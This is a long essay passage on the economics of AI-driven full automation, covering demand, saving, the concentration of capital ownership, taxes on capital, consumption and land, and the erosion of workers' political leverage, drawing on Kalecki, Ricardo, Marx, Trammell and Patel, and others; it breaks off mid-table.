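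Governments could also fill the gap by running deficits. In the full version of the identity, profits after tax equal the sum of investment, owners' consumption, the export surplus and the government's budget deficit, minus workers' saving. The world as a whole can't have an export surplus, but a government deficit of 50 could bring profits back to 100.

It could even do so without borrowing. Suppose the owners still spend only 50, and the government taxes them 50 and gives the money to people without jobs, who spend it. Sales rise to 100, and so do profits before tax. After tax the owners still have 50. Kalecki made a similar argument about taxes on capital in 1937. Owners as a group can support everyone else at no cost to themselves when machines would otherwise be idle, but when the machines are already busy, every good that goes to someone else is one fewer for the owners.

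### Why companies might cut jobs anyway

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show why competing companies would lay off workers even if layoffs destroy demand. In their model, several identical companies sell in the same market, and each decides how many of its tasks to automate.

Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost wage from other sources and spends half of any income in this market, so sales fall by $35. With ten companies, the company that automated the task loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Suppose also that each task is harder to automate than the last, adding a cost that rises by $1 for every percentage point of tasks already automated.

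Each company then automates 66.5% of its tasks, whatever the others do. If the ten could agree on a common rate, they would choose 35%, which would raise their profits by $6.13 for each original job instead of $1.16. More competition makes this worse, because each company bears less of the loss it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fix this. In this example the tax would be $31.50 per task, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals.

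This result depends on how much owners and AI suppliers spend in the market. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing there and that payments to AI suppliers don't come back as sales. Less demand would be lost if either group spent more, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that excess automation remains even when owners spend some of their income. Their model therefore adds a reason for owners' spending to fall short, but it doesn't show that wages are the only possible source of demand.

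### Production for the sake of production

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky disagreed with the underconsumption theorists. He argued in the 1890s and 1900s that total demand could grow while total consumption fell, as long as industries expanded in the right proportions. Machine-makers need iron, iron-makers need coal and machines, and coal mines need machines, so investment can create its own market.

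He built his case on Marx's tables of how industries supply one another, and in one version he let the wage bill fall by 25% a year. The table below is a simplified example with the same fall in wages. Machines last one year and produce 30% more than they cost. After paying wages and covering their own consumption, the owners spend the rest on new machines.

| Year | Output | Wages | Owners' consumption | New machines |
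|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 16 | 8 | 106 |
| 2 | 137.8 | 12 | 8 | 117.8 |
| 3 | 153.1 | 9 | 8 | 136.1 |
| 4 | 177 | 6.8 | 8 | 162.2 |
| 5 | 210.9 | 5.1 | 8 | 197.8 |

Over the five years, total consumption falls by 46% while output grows by 62%, and all of the output is sold. Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its limit. He wrote that if machines replaced all workers but one, that worker would run all the machinery, and owners' profits would not suffer. Iron and coal would be used to make more iron and coal until the minerals ran out. He called the assumption of disappearing workers "wholly arbitrary and unreal" and used it only to test his theory under extreme conditions, but near-total automation would make it fairly realistic.

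The American economist John Bates Clark imagined a similar case in 1898, in which owners save all their extra income and build mills that make more mills forever. He agreed that nothing would go unsold but thought the case was unrealistic.

Marxists of every kind rejected Tugan-Baranovsky's conclusion. Karl Kautsky, then the leading authority on Marxism, insisted that all production is ultimately for human consumption. Rudolf Hilferding, who had borrowed from Tugan-Baranovsky, called the theory "Marxism gone crazy, but still Marxism". The Polish-born revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg made the fullest attack in *The Accumulation of Capital*, complaining that he treated sums on paper as proof of how real economies behave. She also pointed out that the total wage bill was growing in every capitalist country, an objection that would no longer hold if automation shrank the wage bill.

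Luxemburg's main question was who all this production is for. She argued that it can't be for owners, because whatever they consume is not invested, or for workers, because owners hire them to make a profit, not to feed them. If owners build machines only to build more machines, she wrote, the economy is an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that capitalism needs outside buyers, such as less developed regions and governments that buy weapons.

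Bukharin replied in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925) that expansion creates its own buyers, because it raises owners' income, employs additional workers and requires more machines. Automation would remove only the demand from additional workers.

Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg were each partly right. He agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that making coal and steel in order to make more coal and steel is not absurd under capitalism, which aims at profit rather than at meeting people's needs. This counts against Luxemburg, because an economy can sell everything it makes even if its production has no sensible purpose. But he thought a possibility had been mistaken for what actually happens by Tugan-Baranovsky, who never explained why owners would keep investing enough for all the output to be sold.

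An owner who builds a mill to supply other mills needs the other owners to keep building. *Short Note on the Supermultiplier (2020)* describes Kalecki's argument that capitalists could in principle tacitly agree to keep investing. Without such an agreement, owners who expect others to cut back have good reason to cut back first. In *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, Bellofiore (2022) interprets Luxemburg's theory as one of too little investment rather than too little consumption, which brings her closer to Kalecki.

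The historical evidence is weak. Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, cites the rapid growth of Japan, South Korea, Brazil and China as proof that investment can create its own markets. But all four countries employed huge numbers of workers, and several relied on exports, so their growth doesn't show what would happen if wages disappeared.

### Who would pay for the machines?

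Workers save as well as spend. Their saving hardly matters when factories are idle, as in Kalecki's slump, because new investment creates the profits that fund it. But once every machine is in use, building more requires someone to consume less and save.

The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff argued in 2012 that smart machines could reduce the saving that pays for new ones. In their account, machines lower the pay of young workers, who then save less, so the next generation inherits less capital and earns even less.

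Suppose people work when young, save half their wages to buy machines, and live off the machines when old. The machines last one generation. Output is 100 and wages are 60, so the young save 30. An invention then raises output to 120 with the same machines but cuts the labor share to 30%. Wages fall to 36 and saving to 18, so the next generation has 40% fewer machines. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, that generation produces 84 and the one after it 65. Output eventually settles at about 36, even though the technology is better than at the start.

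This decline happens only because the old consume all of their income. If they passed on a seventh of it to the next generation as machines, investment would stay at 30 and output at 120. The outcome therefore depends on whether machine owners save enough to replace the saving workers can no longer afford.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when owners' saving is enough. The inputs in their model are ordinary capital, human labor and artificial labor, which is AI that does tasks as a worker would but that people can build, own and accumulate like other capital. The owners of each input save part of the income it earns.

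Edhan and Hellman define automation breakaway as the point at which

saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labor income ≥ investment needed

The investment needed is the minimum required to maintain the existing machines and AI and keep automating new tasks at a given pace. Further automation depends partly on workers' savings until breakaway, after which it can continue without those savings even if workers still do many tasks. An economy could also automate nearly everything and still need workers' savings to automate further.

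One might expect automation to help only if it raises output, but it can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output. For example, let output be *Y* = *K*^0.4 × *M*^0.6, where *M* combines the two kinds of labor:

*M* = [(1 − *β*)√*L* + *β*√*Λ*]²

*β* is the share of tasks that AI does, *L* is human labor and *Λ* is artificial labor. Suppose *L* is 1 and *Λ* is 0.81, so the economy has less artificial labor than human labor. The table shows what happens when *β* rises from 50% to 60%. Output starts at 100, owners save half their income, and the investment figures are invented.

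| | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98.7 |
| Capital income | 40 | 39.5 |
| Artificial-labor income | 28.4 | 34 |
| Wages | 31.6 | 25.2 |
| Owners' saving | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Investment needed | 35 | 36 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Output falls because artificial labor is spread thinly over more tasks. Wages fall by 6.4, which is more than output does, so owners' income rises by 5.1 and their saving by half of that. The economy passes the breakaway point while producing less. If AI became more plentiful or more capable, so that *Λ* was above 1, the same step would also raise output.

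Breakaway lasts only if each further step adds at least as much to owners' saving as to the cost of continuing. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start to reduce their reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to shrink.

The model assumes that investors keep automating at the required pace. It doesn't explain why they would automate tasks when doing so lowers output, although they might accept a loss now to get better machines later. It also assumes that the economy sells everything it makes. Breakaway therefore shows that owners can afford to continue without workers' savings, but it leaves open Kalecki's question of whether they will spend the money.

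### The AI investment boom

Investment in AI is already a source of demand. AI companies' payments for computing are income for the companies that build and supply data centers, and Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers about $895 billion. How much this spending raises profits in any one country depends on imports. If a data center in the United States costs $100 million and contains $70 million of imported equipment, then in Kalecki's identity it adds $100 million to investment but reduces the export surplus by $70 million. American profits rise by $30 million, and the other $70 million is income for foreign suppliers.

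The leading AI developers have mostly lost money so far, so their spending depends on lenders and investors. This outside funding can come from wealthy owners or from pension funds that invest workers' savings, so we can't use it to judge how close the economy is to breakaway. Relying on it does make the new demand fragile. If lenders cut their funding and nobody else spent more, Kalecki's identity implies that total profits, in the United States and abroad, would fall by as much as the investment did.

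## Who would own the income?

If owners receive nearly all the income, Ricardo's theory of rent suggests that it would go to people who hold things that nobody can make more of. Marx expected large companies to absorb small ones. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel expect income to go to the families that start out richest and save the most.

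### What can't people make more of?

Ricardo's theory explains why landlords collected the surplus in Steedman's economy once the good sites ran out. Ricardo defined rent as payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". This excludes payments for buildings or drainage, which are a return on capital. In his example, three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same outlay. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it, and each farmer keeps 100 quarters. When a growing population pushes farmers onto the second grade, owners of the best land can charge 10 quarters, because a farmer who pays that still keeps 90, the same as a farmer on the second grade. When farmers reach the third grade, rent rises to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second grade, and every farmer keeps 80.

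Ricardo also worked out how this could end if corn became so hard to grow that its price rose from £4 a quarter to £20. Ten men on the best land would still harvest 180 quarters, now worth £3,600. The landlord would take £2,880, the workers £720 and the farmer nothing. Ricardo thought that low profits would stop investment long before then, but that by the time investment stopped, landowners and the receivers of tithes and taxes would already be taking almost everything beyond wages.

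Better farming methods can reverse this rise in rent. In another of Ricardo's examples, four equal investments in land yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain, and rent comes to 60. An improvement that adds 25 quarters to each makes the last investment unnecessary, since the first three now yield 345 quarters and people need only 340. Rent falls to 30. The landlords' income therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than technology improves.

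So far, technology has kept up. Natural resources still account for only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of a rise. Ordinary land is also cheap. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Energy sites could become scarce sooner, and they note that American companies are building data centers in Gulf countries because of their oil. But they expect the share going to resources to approach 100% only when solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

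Chips are a weaker candidate for a lasting rent, because companies can make more of them. Ricardo wrote that owners of the best machinery would earn a rent if each year's new machines were less efficient than the old ones, just as new farmland was less fertile than the land already in use. Chips improve every year, so a shortage can make their owners rich only until manufacturers catch up.

AI models are the strongest near-term candidate for collecting rent, as long as rivals can't copy or match them. Suppose a company gets 90 units of output from a given amount of computing with a free model and 100 with the best model. The best model's owner can charge up to 10 units, just as the owner of the best land can charge for its extra yield. If a rival gives away a model that yields 98, the maximum charge falls to 2. Unlike Ricardo's landlords, the model's owner has to keep it ahead of free alternatives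 to keep collecting rent.

### How large companies absorb small ones

Marx described two ways for capital to gather in fewer hands. The first, which he called concentration, happens as owners reinvest their profits and each one's capital grows. This is slow, and new firms and the division of family fortunes partly offset it. The second, centralization, happens when firms merge or large ones drive small ones out of business.

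A firm that reinvests profits of 10% a year takes 24 years to grow tenfold. If it buys nine rivals of its own size, it grows tenfold at once, although the economy has no more machines than before. Marx thought larger firms could sell more cheaply and that the minimum size for entering an industry would keep rising. He expected credit and joint-stock companies to help firms combine faster, and he saw no natural limit until a single capitalist or company held all of society's capital.

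None of this requires workers. If anything, automation strengthens the advantage of size, because training a model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a billion. It may also weaken the forces that limit concentration. New firms now take market share from old ones, which makes some of their founders rich. Trammell and Patel think this turnover would end if AI systems founded the new firms, because those systems would be capital that existing owners could pass on to their heirs.

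But if a few giant companies dominated the economy, their profits would not necessarily go to a few rich families. If everyone held equal shares in a single company that owned all the machines, everyone would receive the same income. Marx's theory therefore needs to be combined with evidence about who owns the shares to predict who would receive the income.

### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

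Trammell and Patel start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns than everyone else. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because, when machines need workers, each additional machine adds less output than the last, so saving by the rich lowers the return on capital and raises wages. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner digs more wells, water becomes so cheap that the owners' total income falls and everyone else benefits.

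This correction fails once machines are gross substitutes for labor. As capital income replaces wages, the distribution of capital determines the distribution of income.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

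If everyone's assets gained equally from automation, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The biggest gains may come from young companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

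Inequality would still settle at some high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95, if everyone

- faced the same tax rate,
- suffered no shocks to their wealth,
- saved the same share of their income, and
- earned the same return.

The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the conditions on saving and returns will probably not hold, in which case inequality keeps rising.

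Suppose everyone earns the same return on capital. One group starts with 10% of all capital and reinvests 80% of what it earns, while everyone else reinvests 60%.

| Years | Group's share of capital at a 5% return | Group's share at a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 25 | 12% | 21% |
| 50 | 15% | 39% |
| 100 | 23% | 79% |

The gap in saving is the same in both columns, but capital concentrates much faster when the return is high. If the group also earned a higher return than everyone else, its share would grow even faster.

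The same reasoning applies to organizations. US law generally requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% a year could spend that much and still grow by about 15%. Trammell and Patel also expect more families to set up trusts that prevent heirs from spending capital they could not earn back by working.

Countries would diverge too. Poor countries have been able to catch up because imported equipment made their many workers more productive. Without that advantage, their incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

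### How far would it go?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. If some work still needs people, the share reaches 100% only if owners keep accumulating capital forever, which requires each new machine to earn enough to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware appears. If savers also want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. If new machines would earn less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

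Depreciation is a weaker obstacle than this suggests, because a chip becomes obsolete when a better one is available. Suppose $100 buys a chip that can do 100 tasks a day, and a year later $100 buys one that can do 143. The old chip is then worth $70. An owner who earned $33 could spend $3, put $30 into new chips and again have chips worth $100, which could now do 143 tasks a day. If such chips are gross substitutes for labor, the labor share keeps falling even though the value of the capital has not grown. If chips stopped improving, they would lose value only through physical wear, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 5% a year, so the hurdle would be only about 8%.

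Albrecht's broader point still holds. Accumulation could stop because some work still needs people or because land or energy runs short. In the second case, the income would go to the owners of land and energy, as in Ricardo's theory. Inequality could also be extreme even if capital's share of income stayed below 100%. Suppose capital received 70% of income, people owned it as unequally as Americans own shares today (a Gini of 0.9), and everyone earned the same wage. The income Gini would be 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, which matches South Africa's record.

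Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but thinks several unstated assumptions are unlikely to hold. These are that human property rights survive at any scale, that humans continue to own the capital, and that a working government can tax it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on property law to control a superintelligent AI with waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea.

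The table above shows why the assumption about human ownership matters. If an AI system could own property and reinvested everything it earned, its capital would grow faster than that of any human who consumed part of their returns. Starting with 1% of all capital, it would hold 91% after a century if all capital returned 20% a year and everyone else reinvested 60% of that return.

Trammell and Patel say their essay explores what follows if Piketty's model applies, which is a reasonable but partial reply. Their argument still matters for as long as courts enforce ownership, but it doesn't predict how long that would be. If property rights failed, income would go to whoever controlled the machines. Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality is a problem in itself if everyone is rich, but accepts that great wealth can become power.

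### A simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests how different taxes affect ownership. The simulation follows 2,000 households for 600 periods and repeats each run 10 to 12 times with different random events. Households earn different returns on their wealth, and those that earn high returns in one period tend to do so in the next. Each period, low-wealth newcomers replace 2% of households. Machines gradually take over up to about 95% of tasks. A wealth tax leads some owners to hide assets or move them abroad.

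| Policy | Wealth Gini at the end |
|---|---|
| No government | 0.63 |
| Income tax and universal basic income | 0.58 |
| Progressive wealth tax | 0.17 |
| Flat wealth tax | 0.15 |

Taxing wealth reduces inequality far more than taxing income does. A wealth tax of 1% a year lowers the Gini to about 0.19. These effects are probably overstated, because the government takes part of the tax in shares at their accounting value and share prices don't fall. The government also builds up a large stake in companies, which doesn't count toward any household's wealth.

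We can't use the simulation to tell whether inequality would rise forever, because it assumes that machines and workers are gross complements, which preserves the correction that Trammell and Patel expect to disappear, and because the newcomers keep breaking up old fortunes. It does support their emphasis on returns, since the wealth Gini without a government rises from 0.44 to 0.75 when the typical gap between households' returns rises from 3 to 7 percentage points.

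In a second version of the model, a foreign company owns the AI models and charges license fees worth about 13% of the country's output. It uses the fees to buy shares in domestic companies and ends up owning about 69% of the country's capital.

| Tax | Revenue from capital (% of output) | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
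| 30% on license fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The corporate tax raises almost nothing, because companies can deduct the license fees from their profits. The robot tax raises some money but doesn't apply to the fees. The ranking of these taxes is more reliable than the amounts, because the size of the fee is an assumption and, in the model, the foreign owner can spend it only on the country's assets. If the owner spent some of it on the country's exports, less of the capital would become foreign-owned.

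### The cost of taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital. They accept that it would do much more economic harm than it would today, because it discourages saving, which drives growth under full automation.

Suppose a tax leads people to save 40% of income instead of 50%. In today's economy, with a capital share of 40%, output would end up about 14% lower than otherwise, but growth would return to 2% a year. In an AK economy where each machine produces output worth half its cost in a year and 5% of machines wear out annually, growth would drop permanently from 20% to 15%. Output would be 57% lower than otherwise after 20 years and 88% lower after 50.

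Even the slower-growing economy would be about a thousand times larger after 50 years, so heavy taxes would not leave people poor in absolute terms. Keeping everyone out of poverty would also require much lower taxes than limiting inequality. If output grew a hundredfold, giving everyone today's average income would cost 1% of that output.

While people still work, the cost falls on wages. Albrecht argues that savers who need a certain return after tax will invest less until each machine earns enough to cover the tax as well. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their pay drops. For example, suppose savers need 4% a year after tax and machines lose 5% of their value, so a machine must earn 9% of its cost. A 20% tax on income after depreciation raises this to 10%. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, these are the long-run effects:

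| | Capital share of 40% | Capital share of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the capital stock | 16% | 30% |
| Fall in wages | 7% | 22% |
| Wages lost (% of original output) | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Tax revenue (% of original output) | 3.7 | 5.5 |

In this example, workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. The result depends on savers not accepting a lower return, and it takes time because a new tax falls first on the owners of existing machines. It also supports Albrecht's warning against using a policy designed for full automation before we reach it. Once there are no wages left to lose, the harm from the tax is slower growth.

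### Why machines would move abroad

Capital is already easier to move than people, which is one reason governments tax it less than wages. Trammell and Patel give three reasons to expect capital to become more mobile.

Fast growth makes it easy to shift capital by investing new profits elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of machinery in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. With a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much machinery as the first after about eight years. With a 100% return, it would take about seven months. Quick depreciation has a similar effect. If machines lost 30% of their value a year and the investor only replaced what wore out, putting all the replacements in the second country, that country would have about three times as much machinery as the first after two years.

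Factories now need skilled workers nearby, which limits where owners can build them. Factories without workers could operate almost anywhere, at least until energy or other resources became scarce. New technology might also let owners put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system.

The wealth tax looks effective in the simulation partly because the simulation assumes that owners move only about 2% of their wealth abroad for each percentage point of tax. That figure comes from studies of how rich people have responded in the past. If Trammell and Patel are right about mobility, owners would move much more.

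They therefore think a capital tax would need an international agreement, which would be hard to enforce. In 2010, the United States pushed Switzerland to give up bank secrecy by threatening to tax payments to Swiss banks. It could do this because tax havens have small economies. If capital alone drove growth, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Even a worldwide tax would not solve Albrecht's problem, because savers could still respond by saving less.

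### Inheritances

Trammell and Patel think taxing large inheritances would reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money left over because they died earlier than expected. Governments could use the revenue to add to small inheritances or give every newborn some capital.

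Mowshowitz replies that an inheritance tax would raise little if AI helped cure aging and the richest owners stopped dying. It would also not reach capital owned by AI systems. Until then, it could slow the growth of family fortunes, though the rich could still move assets abroad before they died.

### A flat tax on consumption

Governments will need a replacement for wage taxes in any case. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most a wage tax could raise. If people work 0.5% more for each 1% rise in take-home pay, the maximum is 46% of output when capital's share of income is 40%, but only 9.5% when it is 90%. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of output.

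They favor a flat tax on consumption with the revenue shared equally. If the rate never changes, people gain nothing by spending earlier or later, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. It works like a one-time levy on the wealth people already have. A 25% consumption tax, for example, has the same effect as taking 20% of initial capital, because either one leaves an owner with $100 of goods for every $125 of capital.

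In Steedman's economy of 100 people, ten owners consume all 100 consumption goods. A 100% tax on these goods doubles their price, and sharing the revenue equally lets everyone buy half a good. The owners then get 5.5 goods each and the other 90 people get 0.5 each. With a 900% tax, the owners get 1.9 each and everyone else gets 0.9. Total consumption and the number of machines stay the same, so growth doesn't change.

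Such high rates would encourage people to evade the tax or make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if governments can't raise the consumption tax far enough, they should add a modest tax on capital income. A small tax on capital redistributes income and slows growth very little, but the harm to growth rises quickly as the rate goes up.

Trammell and Patel object that a flat consumption tax shares out goods but leaves the machines, and the power that comes with owning them, with the same few people. An owner pays no tax while reinvesting everything. Owners can also postpone their spending if they expect the government to cut the tax later. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends largely on whether the goal is to equalize consumption or ownership.

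A consumption tax would also not reach AI systems that use resources for purposes other than human consumption. For this case, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4%.

### Taxing land and energy

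Ricardo's theory suggests taxing land rent, which has neither of the main drawbacks of taxing capital. Landowners can't move land abroad, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. They also can't pass the tax on. In Ricardo's example, the price of corn depends on the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, which pays no rent. If the government took 15 of the 20 quarters of rent from the best land, its owner would still prefer the remaining 5 to nothing, and the price of corn would stay the same.

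John Stuart Mill, in *On Rent* (1848), described landowners as the only large class that receives a share of output for owning something nobody produced. He thought society could regulate this natural monopoly or hold it in trust for everyone.

But a tax on resources can't raise more than resources earn, which is about 5% of income. It would do little to limit inequality among owners of machines, though it could still help people who own none. If output grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of today's output. The tax could raise a larger share of income if Ricardo's limits took hold and more of income went to the owners of land and energy.

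The same reasoning supports taxing the rent on AI models, but models differ from land in two ways. They have to be built, so too high a tax would discourage new ones, and companies can move their legal ownership abroad. A tax on AI revenue where the customers live, as in the simulation, deals with the move abroad but would still discourage new models if it were too high.

### Public ownership

Marx's remedy follows from his theory of centralization. He expected that once a few large companies ran production, the workers they had trained and organized would take them over. *The Historical Tendency of Capitalist Accumulation*, a study guide to the chapter of *Capital* where he makes this argument, interprets the result as common ownership of land and the means of production. Under full automation, the machines would be just as easy to run in common, but the factories would have no workforce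 to seize them.

Trammell and Patel think public ownership would have some economic advantages under full automation. If large pools of capital earn higher returns, a single state-owned pool would earn the most, and the government could share the proceeds equally. Public ownership would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could run competing companies on the state's behalf. Trammell and Patel prefer widely spread private ownership on political grounds, because it keeps power from concentrating in a single owner.

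Governments could also own part of the economy. A public fund that holds half of all shares receives half of the profits, as much as a 50% tax on profits would raise, but unlike the tax, it leaves private investors the full return on their own shares. But a government would need taxes or debt to buy the shares, and seizing them may deter future investors.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest creating public investment funds or giving citizens their own stakes in AI companies before AI replaces most workers. This would work as insurance. If AI displaced workers and made its owners rich, the public would already own part of the gains, and if it didn't, the public would still own ordinary shares. The protection would be small unless the stakes were large. To pay every citizen half of the average income in an economy without wages, a fund would have to own half of the capital, and its holdings would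 have to grow as fast as private ones while it paid out its profits. In an AK economy, a fund that paid out all its profits would stop growing, and its share of the capital would shrink toward zero as private owners reinvested.

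## What would happen to political power?

Taxes on capital, public funds and shared ownership all need a government willing to create them. People who live by working have some power over governments because employers, tax collectors and generals need them. Economists were already debating two centuries ago how much a country needs its people.

### The king and the crank

Adam Smith thought a country became more powerful by employing more workers. Ricardo disagreed. He believed a country can raise taxes only from profits and rents, because moderate wages just cover the cost of keeping workers. If five million people can produce food and clothing for ten million, the surplus supports five million others, who can serve as soldiers or sailors. If it takes seven million people to produce enough for twelve million, the surplus still supports only five million. As long as profits and rents were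 the same, Ricardo wrote, it did not matter "whether the nation consists of ten or of twelve millions of inhabitants".

The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi mocked Ricardo's reasoning in 1819. By that logic, he replied, the ideal would be for the king to live alone on the island and turn a crank while automatons did all the work of England. Marx copied out Ricardo's passage and Sismondi's reply in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, adding that for Ricardo "men are nothing, the product everything". He was more admiring in his notebooks of the early 1860s, published as *Theories of Surplus Value*, where he credited Ricardo with stating the aims of capitalist production "consistently and ruthlessly".

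Sismondi was a little unfair to Ricardo, who was answering a claim about national power, not about how many people should live. But the surplus Ricardo described made a country powerful only because it fed soldiers and officials, and Sismondi's king needs neither. A ruler would be in the king's position if machines did the work of soldiers and officials as well as farmers.

### What workers can withhold

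Workers can strike, stop paying taxes, refuse to fight or refuse to obey. Automation weakens these threats in different ways and perhaps at different times.

A strike hurts owners only if their machines need workers. In the Cobb-Douglas economy described earlier, capital receives 40% of output, and owners would lose all of it if everyone stopped working. In Restrepo's housing example, with 99 units of compute per worker, the economy builds 80 houses per worker each month. If every worker went on strike, the machines would still build 79.2. The missing 0.8 of a house equals the wage that employers no longer pay, so the owners lose nothing.

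A strike can be strong even when labor's share of income is small. If a few people still kept the power stations running, they could stop the whole economy. But they might use that leverage mainly to raise their own pay, as Steedman's last programmers could.

Taxes on wages give governments a reason to care whether people have jobs. They may also have helped spread the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on the causes of democracy and reports that citizens demanded voting rights in return for paying higher taxes in wartime. As wages shrink, governments would rely on taxing capital, whose owners can threaten to move it abroad. People without jobs would still pay consumption taxes, but often with money the government had given them, so refusing to pay would put little pressure on it.

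Military service worked in a similar way. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, when rulers needed large numbers of willing soldiers. Autonomous weapons would reduce that need, though von Knebel doesn't expect drones to replace everyone in the armed forces soon.

Disobedience may be the hardest threat for rulers to remove, because even dictators rely on police and officials who might ignore an order. AI could replace some of them and help the rest find and stop protesters. Boix, a political scientist, expects AI to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people. It could also help dictators manage their economies, which Soviet planners could not do well because they could not process enough information.

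People can vote without having a job, and politicians listen closely to retired voters. But those voters live in countries where other people staff the army, the police and the courts, so their influence does not show how much power voters would have if machines did those jobs too.

### The class that was supposed to take over

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that capitalism produces "its own grave-diggers". Factories bring together workers, who learn to act together because they share a workplace and an employer. A fully automated factory has no workers to bring together, so automation removes the group that was supposed to overthrow capitalism.

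Some Marxists put their hopes in the unemployed instead. Ramin Ramtin's book *Capitalism and Automation* predicted a small layer of software engineers, a vast number of people no company could use, and a smaller group whose main job would be to stop the unemployed from rebelling. Ramtin expected the unemployed to bring on capitalism's final crisis. Marx similarly remarked that a fall in total employment would cause a revolution.

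In *A class of robots?*, a review of Ramtin's book, Harman (1991) replied that mass unemployment makes people bitter but doesn't by itself produce a lasting revolutionary movement. He argued that such a movement needs roots in the workplace, where workers already have to act together. He also thought the remaining engineers would face more pressure than Ramtin expected, because owners would need more surplus value from each of them and could train unemployed people to replace them.

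Companies usually keep a machine until it has paid for itself, so Harman's main answer was that many of Ramtin's robots would not arrive until well into the next century. By then, he expected capitalism to have gone through severe slumps while it still had many workers. This answer works only if the revolution comes before full automation, because nobody could carry one out afterward if Harman is right that revolutions need organized workers.

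More recent writers in the Marxian tradition tend to describe possible outcomes. Moraitis argues that rising productivity makes more labor superfluous but also creates free time, which a different kind of society could share out. Cooper, writing on heteconomist, thinks people will get free access to a workerless society's output only if they press for it. He expects long periods of mass unemployment amid plenty to cause extreme conflict, but thinks people might accept the existing system if their living standards kept rising.

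Cooper replaces the working class with the general population. That leaves open how people could force owners to give up anything once the owners no longer needed them.

### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but poor people had reason to expect the payments to stop once the threat of revolution passed. The vote was a more credible promise because it let poor people set taxes in later years too.

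Suppose 90 poor people earn 5 each a year and ten rich people earn 55 each. If poor people could vote, they would tax everyone's income at 40%, the highest rate that doesn't drive production out of the taxed economy, and share the revenue equally among all 100 people. Each poor person would then have 7 and each rich person 37. If they staged a revolution instead, they would seize everything but destroy 46% of it, leaving each of them 6 a year.

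A revolution is possible only in some years, perhaps after a slump or a lost war. In those years, the rich can keep power and offer the same payments that voters would choose, but they will stop paying when the threat is over. The table shows what such payments are worth to a poor person in a year when revolution is possible, as a steady annual income. It assumes that people value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's.

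| Share of years in which revolution is possible | Value of temporary payments | Are they enough to prevent revolution? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | No, the rich must extend the vote |
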